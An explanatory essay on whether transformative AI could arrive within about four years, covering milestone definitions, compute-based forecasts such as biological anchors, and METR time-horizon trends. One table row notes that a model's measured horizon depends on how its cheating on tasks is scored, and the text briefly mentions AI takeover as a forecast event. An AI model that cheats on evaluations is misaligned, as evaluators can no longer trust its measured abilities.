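# Transformative AI within about four years: what such forecasts rest on and whether they are plausible

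## What a four-year forecast claims

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive range from next year to the next century. Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect it within about four years, and forecasts this short are fairly new. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) repeats the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, "short timelines" meant ten to twenty years. Many people now considered sceptics expect a wait of roughly that length.

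A four-year forecast places a named AI milestone about four years after the forecast date. How bold it is depends mostly on the milestone, and people use the names for milestones inconsistently.

### The milestones

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

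- It can do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- It can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It is itself the driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

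The short version is about an effect on the world, while much of the detailed version is about what the systems can do. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the short one, though neither strictly implies the other. The difference matters a great deal for dates, because a company could own a machine capable of most of the world's jobs for years before most of those jobs changed.

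Readers also tend to underrate the size of the change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution", which usually denotes a much smaller shift. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. But the impact need not have happened by the forecast date, so long as AI has by then made it more or less unavoidable. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers set a lower bar, using the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

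Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Karnofsky quoted a stricter definition from Wikipedia, which requires a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article that argued the best current AI already counts as AGI. He would set a higher standard, but he agrees that the matter is debatable. "AGI within four years" can therefore mean something that has already happened or something close to the end of human office work.

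*AI Futures Model* (2025) uses more precise definitions. It mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts a series of milestones, each harder than the one before. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of April 2025 about AI taking over AI research.

The first is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a leading AI company has one when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares AI alone with people alone, so a company with an Automated Coder could still get plenty of value from its engineers, because the two together may do better than either. The project's model allows the AI 5% of the company's computing power for the job.

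The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, it needs what the project calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the model, its taste has to match that of a staff whose researchers are all as good as the company's best. By definition, it is also an Automated Coder.

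Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's test, the AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's computing power for AI. The project uses this milestone for "AGI" when it plots its forecasts.

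Transformative AI has no fixed place in that order. Karnofsky intended the term to be less restrictive than AGI, since AI might transform the world through a few fields, for example by generating hypotheses and designing experiments, while remaining poor at much else. On that reading, transformative AI could come before Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But if the term requires that society has already changed, it may come long after, because factories, laws and habits must change as well.

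Two people who agree about AI can still give different dates when asked when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the question differently. Suppose both expect AI to be able to do any remote job by 2029. One answers 2029. The other takes the question to be about when AI will actually be doing most of those jobs, allows six years for firms to reorganise, and answers 2035.

The dates in real forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. These milestones are so similar that much of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, which is a reason to distrust the answers as well as to read the definitions. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed other events that people may be forecasting: an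 impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction.

### Probability, condition and date

For anyone to check or use a forecast, it needs not only a milestone and a year but also a probability distribution over possible arrival years and a condition under which the forecast holds.

Ord describes the probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave for when Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive. The single most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he thinks the chance reaches 50%, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out 10% at each end, runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive in the past but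 could still be decades away. Ord objects to summarizing this distribution as "4 years", which almost everybody would hear as "between 3 and 5 years".

The press has confused the most likely year with the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with a newer median-type figure and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. Part of the difference was a real change, but comparing two different measures made the change look bigger.

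"Plausible" and "likely" are also different claims. A reasonable convention is to call an event plausible if its chance is at least 10%, and likely if its chance is above 50%. In 2016 Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI within twenty years was plausible, giving it a chance of at least 10%. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives about a one in five chance that it comes within five years. On his numbers, arrival within four years is plausible but unlikely.

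Then there is the condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts suppose AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Until then its documentation had implied that the authors allowed for such slowdowns, while some of them were explicitly assuming the opposite. A reader who wants to know what will happen in the world has to put the slowdown back in:

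P(milestone) = P(milestone if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(milestone if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI down. A reader who accepts that figure also thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the milestone's chance to 10%. The reader's overall figure is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 45%, so the reader considers the milestone slightly less likely than not even though the two agree about the technology.

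The window also moves. "Four years away" meant 2027 to someone speaking in 2023, and it means late 2030 to someone speaking in December 2026. Three dated claims show how much the details vary:

- In November 2023 Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for the year when 99% of the jobs then fully remote would be automatable. This is a true four-year forecast, and it falls due in 2027.
- In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This one spans about two years and a demanding milestone.
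- On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

All three are about what AI will be able to do. None of the forecasters claims that society will have changed by the date named.

The November 2026 forecast also shows how the probability changes with the milestone, even when the forecasters and the evidence stay the same. The authors call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "likely", but they give 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, as Zvi quotes them. Zvi puts even the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

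Giving a calendar year instead of saying "four years away" also makes it easier to notice when the predicted date moves back by a year every year, which is a bad sign. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away in 2023 and, by Ord's account, about four years away again in 2026, though for slightly different milestones.

### Compute, benchmarks and doubling times

Most arguments for a date extend a measured trend, and a few terms come up in all of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The figures are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10^26 operations is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^24. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

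The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If that time is d, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a period t. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles nearly seven times in four years and ends up about 116 times as large. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles twelve times and ends up 4,096 times as large. The three-month difference in doubling time changes the result by a factor of 35, which is why forecasters argue over discrepancies in the data that look small.

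Forecasters can also agree on every future benchmark score and still disagree on the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as its example. At the time, Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil was publicly arguing for several decades. More benchmark results will not settle their disagreement about how much such results reveal about progress towards human-level AI, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between them.

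### Does it help to count the routes?

One argument for short timelines is that there are many ways to get there. A version from 2025 has seven routes to transformative AI by 2035:

1. Developers keep adding training compute, fix the problems that come up on the way, and need nothing else.
2. Added compute runs into a limit, such as money, but AI brings in enough investment to pay for more of it.
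3. Compute stalls, and AI that does AI research keeps progress going at its current pace. By then the systems are close enough for this to suffice.
4. Compute stalls, and AI research done by AI speeds progress up so much that the remaining distance hardly matters.
5. Compute keeps growing and AI research done by AI adds to it.
6. A new approach to building AI succeeds without relying on either mechanism. The list has two routes of this kind, which makes seven.

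As the argument stands, having so many routes does not justify more confidence in an early arrival. The routes have no probabilities attached, and their number depends on how finely one divides them. Splitting the first into a version with human-written training data and a version with machine-generated data would bring the total to eight without making early arrival any more likely. One could just as well count the ways in which AI fails to arrive by 2035.

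The overall chance depends on how likely each of the seven routes is. If they exclude one another, a 2% chance for each adds up to 14%, which is plausible, while 8% for each adds up to 56%, which is likely. The list gives no basis for choosing between these totals. The routes also share assumptions. The third, fourth and fifth all need AI that is good at AI research, so all three could fail if AI doesn't become good at it.

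The list answers the simple objection that transformative AI cannot come soon because compute will hit a limit. Compute does hit a limit on several of the routes, so the objector also has to explain why the substitutes fail. But the list's deadline is 2035, and a four-year forecast made in December 2026 allows about five years less.

For transformative AI in the full sense to arrive by late 2030, four things all have to be true. The capability has to be near enough, whether measured in training compute or in the length of task that AI can finish. Success on benchmarks has to carry over to real work. Supplies of chips, electricity, money and data have to keep growing until about 2030, or AI that does AI research has to make up the shortfall. Whether it can depends partly on how much AI already speeds up that research. Finally, firms, laboratories and governments have to use the systems quickly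 enough to change society within the same four years.

Five independent links with an 80% chance each would give 0.8^5, or about 33%, for the whole chain. The real links are not independent, and AI research done by AI can partly make up for missing compute, so multiplying their probabilities could easily give too low a figure. A forecaster whose milestone is the Automated Coder can omit the last link.

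## Estimating the computing power that transformative AI would need

One of the oldest ways to date advanced AI is to assume that developers will build it once they can afford enough computing power. The forecaster guesses how much computing power it takes to train such a system, projects how much developers will have in each coming year, and picks the first year in which they will have enough. The AI Futures Project traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who started from estimates of how many operations per second a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

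Newer versions use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If better algorithms let a developer match a 2022 result with a tenth of the operations, each operation now counts as ten. This measure combines the effects of more money, cheaper chips and better algorithms in one number.

Forecasters can project the supply of computing power from measured trends. Estimating how much they would need to train a transformative AI is harder, because nobody has trained one yet.

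### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, that runs to over 200 pages. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several possible answers. Epoch AI lays out the six she used in a visual summary of the report:

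- The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes from birth to the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor counts what all our ancestors' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm.
- The genome anchor takes a model that computes as much per second as a brain and has as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes.
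- Three neural network anchors take a model with the same brain-like speed but as many parameters as neural networks of that speed usually have. They assume short, medium or long horizons.

A horizon here is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Someone balancing a broom can tell in under a second whether an adjustment helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years. Training compute is roughly the number of operations per second of experience, times the seconds in each example (the horizon), times the number of examples, so long horizons require a great deal of compute.

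To project how much computation would be available, Cotra assumed that its price halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5x a year (1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41).

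The table gives her weights and median requirements. The last two columns come from a simplified version of the method, which starts from the 10^23 operations that GPT-3 took in 2020 and uses a constant growth rate, either 2.5x a year or the 12x that later measurements suggest.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed | Reached at 2.5x a year | Reached at 12x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2033 | 2025 |
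| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2043 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2045 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2055 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2065 | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. Her full calculation, which spread each requirement over a wide range, gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

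### How the date moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast to an earlier date, about 2040. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The first reasons she listed all concerned how much computing power would be needed. She had pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, above all scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because that would soon produce an AI scientist. If people would need ten years to work out how to train one, automated developers that made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year. She had also expected a transformative model to need practice at learning unfamiliar skills efficiently, which requires long horizons. An AI that only has to write code and run experiments might not need that practice.

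In a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked Cotra whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that her forecast had been close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had predicted.

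Cotra based her figure mostly on one paper, which used retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 to measure the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 model. That amount fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks. Even without Cotra's adjustment, halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only about 1.7x a year.

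Alexander thinks that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast close to today's. The simplified calculation roughly supports this. If algorithms improve 3x a year and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, effective compute grows 5.6x a year and reaches the medium-horizon anchor in about 2035 instead of 2049.

But the estimated requirement has come down too. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox revised Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would be able to do all economic tasks in about 2040. Crox updated the growth rates to match Epoch AI's measurements, with training compute growing 4–5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, or about 12x a year together. That moved the date to late 2034. To get to around 2030, he also had to cut the requirement from 10^36 effective operations to 2 × 10^32, a change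 he calls more debatable.

He got the lower figure by extrapolating from existing AI. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 stood at about 10^27 effective operations, counted with 2022 algorithms, and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, weighted by economic value, within a range of 1% to 10%. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take six orders of magnitude more effective computing power, and Crox used that curve to calculate the requirement. The six orders of magnitude are also a guess. Crox's conservative scenario assumes eight, which raises the requirement to 10^35. His aggressive scenario assumes 4.5 and has AI able to do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

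Other forecasters have also stopped basing their estimates on the brain. According to *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's compute and its errors, to estimate when people could no longer tell the model's output from a human's. The estimate depends heavily on how strict that test is. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

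### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind for a date in the 2020s. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He estimated that effective compute grew by roughly 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two models.

He expected future gains of about half an order of magnitude a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let people get more out of a model's existing abilities, such as having it reason step by step before answering. He forecast three to six more orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2027. He compared the previous four years of progress to a preschooler becoming a high-school student, and argued that another jump of similar size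 could well produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

His estimate of the inputs has held up well. Epoch AI's figure of 12x a year is slightly more than the one order of magnitude he assumed. The reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 are also the kind of unhobbling he had in mind, and Alexander counts their arrival as one of only two real kinks in AI's trends. It is too early to know whether his 2027 date is right. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used a more detailed method and reached a similar date, calling a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027.

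The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It has no units, so nobody can check that the step from high-school student to researcher is the same size as the one before it. GPT-4 also could not learn an unfamiliar job over a summer, as a good student can. Aschenbrenner still had to guess how much computing power transformative AI would need, and he guessed that one more jump would be enough.

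### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's forecast went wrong in large part because of the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed, and estimates of that rate still differ widely. Crox used Epoch AI's figure of about 3x a year. Another estimate has a central value of about 6x and a range of 1–50x, where 1x means no improvement. Estimates of "catch-up" progress run from 16x to 60x a year.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match something a leading model has already done. Later developers know that the result is possible, can train on the leading model's answers, and can use cleaner data. A company trying to do something for the first time has no better model to learn from. The catch-up rate is therefore good for predicting how soon today's best abilities will take little compute, but it probably overstates how quickly algorithmic progress makes new abilities achievable.

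The wide range around 6x has a different cause. Companies increased compute, improved their data and changed their algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The choice of task also affects the estimate, as the AlexNet figure showed.

Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute is also open to question. Crox warns that some improvements may not carry over to the next generation of models, and that an algorithm's benefit may depend on how much compute is used with it. If so, effective compute is a convenient summary of past progress but a less reliable guide to models a thousand times larger.

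Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, makes the measure even less reliable. In the debate over *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one participant estimated that it is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary pre-training and said that its gains spread less widely than people had expected. If that is right, an operation used for reinforcement learning does not have the same effect as one used for pre-training, and adding them together hides the difference.

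### What four years of growth would buy

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. Over four years that is 15^4, or about 50,000x, which is 4.7 orders of magnitude. Other assumptions give quite different distances:

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Combined | Orders of magnitude in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
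| 5x | 1x | 5x | 2.8 |
| 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 3.5 |
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 4.7 |
| 5x | 6x | 30x | 5.9 |
| 5x | 50x | 250x | 9.6 |

The 2.5x row covers the case where chips, power or money start to run short. The 50x row is the top of the uncertainty range, and a forecaster would need strong evidence to rely on it.

On these grounds, a four-year forecast implies that the requirement lies within roughly 3.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of today's best models. Crox's estimates provide a rough test. If effective compute has kept growing at 12x a year from his 10^27 in late 2024, it is about 10^29 in late 2026. His central requirement is about three orders of magnitude above that, within reach even if compute growth halves. His conservative requirement of 10^35 is almost six above, and reaching it by late 2030 would require the 6x rate for algorithms. The 10^36 in Davidson's original model is nearly seven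 above. Algorithms would have to improve about 10x a year to reach it by then if compute grows 5x a year.

Reasonable changes to the assumed growth rate shift the estimate of attainable computing power by two or three orders of magnitude, but serious forecasters have defended estimates of the required computing power that differ by more than that.

### Three forecasters and one disputed number

In late 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil together for a three-hour written discussion, *AI Timelines*. They discussed when AI could take over 99% of fully remote jobs, the question behind Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

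Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed, but not about the growth rate. When Habryka suggested that algorithms had hardly improved lately, Erdil estimated the gain at about one doubling a year, and Cotra and Kokotajlo both endorsed his comment.

Kokotajlo said his estimate of the computing power needed was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He put less trust in the comparison with the brain and thought that most of the training could use short examples. He imagined 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, followed by at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If each short prediction covers a second, the long tasks add at most as much experience as all the short ones, so they at most double the computing power needed. Making all 100 trillion examples twelve days long would multiply it by a million.

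By 2023 Cotra had come to agree with much of this. She still thought that larger models and more tinkering would be needed, because models at the time were poor at learning new things from a few examples and failed on unusual inputs. Kokotajlo doubted that an AI able to work as a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed would need four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4. Cotra replied that four orders of magnitude was less than two GPT generations and sounded about right to her.

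Three orders of magnitude can separate a median of 4 years from one of 13 because Kokotajlo and Cotra both expected growth to slow. That much growth takes about two and a half years at 15x a year, but seven and a half at 2.5x. In 2023 companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on chips that were already available. Once they were spending tens of billions of dollars on a training run, they would have to wait for new factories and power supplies. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would meet the requirement before growth slowed, and Cotra gave that about 25%. She noted that the difference between 25% and 50% is small in terms of evidence and hard to argue about.

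Erdil expected training runs to reach 10^28 to 10^30 operations within five to ten years, and doubted that even 10^30 would be enough to produce AI that could replace people at most tasks. He expected such systems to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others, citing reports that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He said he would move substantially towards shorter timelines if AI could transfer what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks, for example if a system trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game within about an hour.

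AI has since progressed faster than Erdil expected. He thought it might reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. In a later comment he shortened his median from 40 years to 30. He shortened it no further because, in his view, AI's coherence over long tasks and ability to act independently had improved only about as fast as he had predicted. Cotra also shortened her median substantially, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take people a few hours.

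### What if no amount of compute is enough?

All these calculations assume that some finite amount of effective compute would be enough. A sceptic can reply that current methods lack something that larger models will never supply, perhaps the ability to learn a new skill as quickly as a person. No amount of compute would then be enough until somebody has a new idea, and growth trends cannot predict when that will happen. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the biological anchors partly for this reason, although he expected the new idea to make AI arrive sooner than Cotra estimated.

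The standard answer is the evolution anchor. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, so a search with as much computation should be able to do it again. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that evolution also needed a world for its creatures to live in, and that simulating a rich enough one could take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. Counting only the computation in nervous systems may therefore give too low a figure. Erdil raised a subtler problem in the discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo. Only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so our own existence may make success look easier than it is. He concluded that correcting for this made little difference, but he trusted such arguments less because he had overlooked the problem at first.

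Even if the bound holds, it gives little support to a four-year forecast, because it doesn't show that the amount of computation within reach by 2030 would be enough. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is about twelve orders of magnitude more than was used to train today's models.

Progress since 2020 is evidence against the strong form of the objection. Models have kept improving as developers added compute and refined their algorithms, and Alexander notes that no shift as large as the one Yudkowsky expected has been necessary so far. This is good evidence that more compute keeps helping, but weaker evidence that compute will supply every missing ability. Erdil made this point in 2023, saying he expected larger models to become more capable even if scaling never reached AGI.

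The objection is best treated as a probability. In 2023 Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a compute-based model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. Suppose a reader gives the same 50% chance that scaling is enough and, if it is, a 40% chance that four years of growth in computing power would meet the requirement. The chance of reaching the capability in that time is then 20%, not counting the possibility of a lucky new idea. With the same 40%, the reader's confidence that scaling is enough would have to fall below 25% for the total to drop below 10%, the threshold for calling an event plausible.

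## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Some forecasts extend a trend in what AI can already do, rather than guessing how much computing power transformative AI would need, as compute-based forecasts must. The best-known such trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the model takes. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, one can calculate when AI will complete tasks that take people a month or a year.

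### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
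3. The model attempts every task several times, with tools for writing and running code.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near 0% on long ones, and the horizon is the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a lot. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

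METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some misreadings of these numbers. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and AI is usually several times faster on those it completes. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to a project, and someone who already knows it would often be much quicker.

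### Results from GPT-4 onwards

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
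| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours | depends on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | newer, longer tasks |

The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's value rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, although the model had not changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are a little high. The value for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from the news site The Information.

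The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the larger set of tasks gives a similar figure, 196 days. But growth has sped up. On the larger set, METR calculates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, and Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months.

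Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The old set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, and the new set gave 89 days for mostly the same models. Estimates also depend on the period measured. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used the old set and put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, compared with about 210 days historically.

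*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), gives another reason for caution. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and late 2024, which would have made progress in those years look faster than it was.

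But growth hasn't slowed since the models left that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, a doubling about every three months. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time of anywhere from two to five months. About four months therefore seems a fair central estimate, with seven months as the cautious case.

Progress in 2026 surprised even people close to the measurements. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March she already considered this much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, AI reached her 80th percentile before the end of the year.

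### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose AI has to complete tasks of length T, its horizon today is h, and the horizon doubles every d months. The wait in months is:

d × log2(T / h)

In April 2026, Mythos Preview could complete 16-hour tasks half the time. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. Those doublings would take 28 months if task length doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven, so AI would complete year-long tasks half the time by about August 2028 or May 2030.

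Requiring a higher success rate makes the date later. An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is about 9.3 doublings short of a working year, which would take 37 or 65 months, depending on the doubling time. If AI was at that level in April 2026, it would reach a working year in May 2029 or September 2031. Of the four dates, only September 2031 misses a deadline of late 2030. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam shows a slightly higher 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, about four hours. Using his value would make the two dates based on the 80% horizon only a month or two earlier.

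A more recent starting point is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 with a time horizon of 40 hours. Reaching a working year from there would take 5.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in about 20 months, in May 2028. If it doubles every seven months, that would take about 40 months, until around the start of 2030.

So AI could complete year-long software tasks by 2030 without any further acceleration, and could complete them half the time even if the faster growth of recent years doesn't continue. The starting value matters less than the doubling time. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was only 8 hours, AI would reach year-long tasks one doubling later, a delay of four to seven months, while the choice between doubling times changes the date by 21 months.

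But the calculation assumes that the trend will continue for nearly as many doublings as there were between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. Growth in computing power helped produce those earlier doublings, and that growth may slow.

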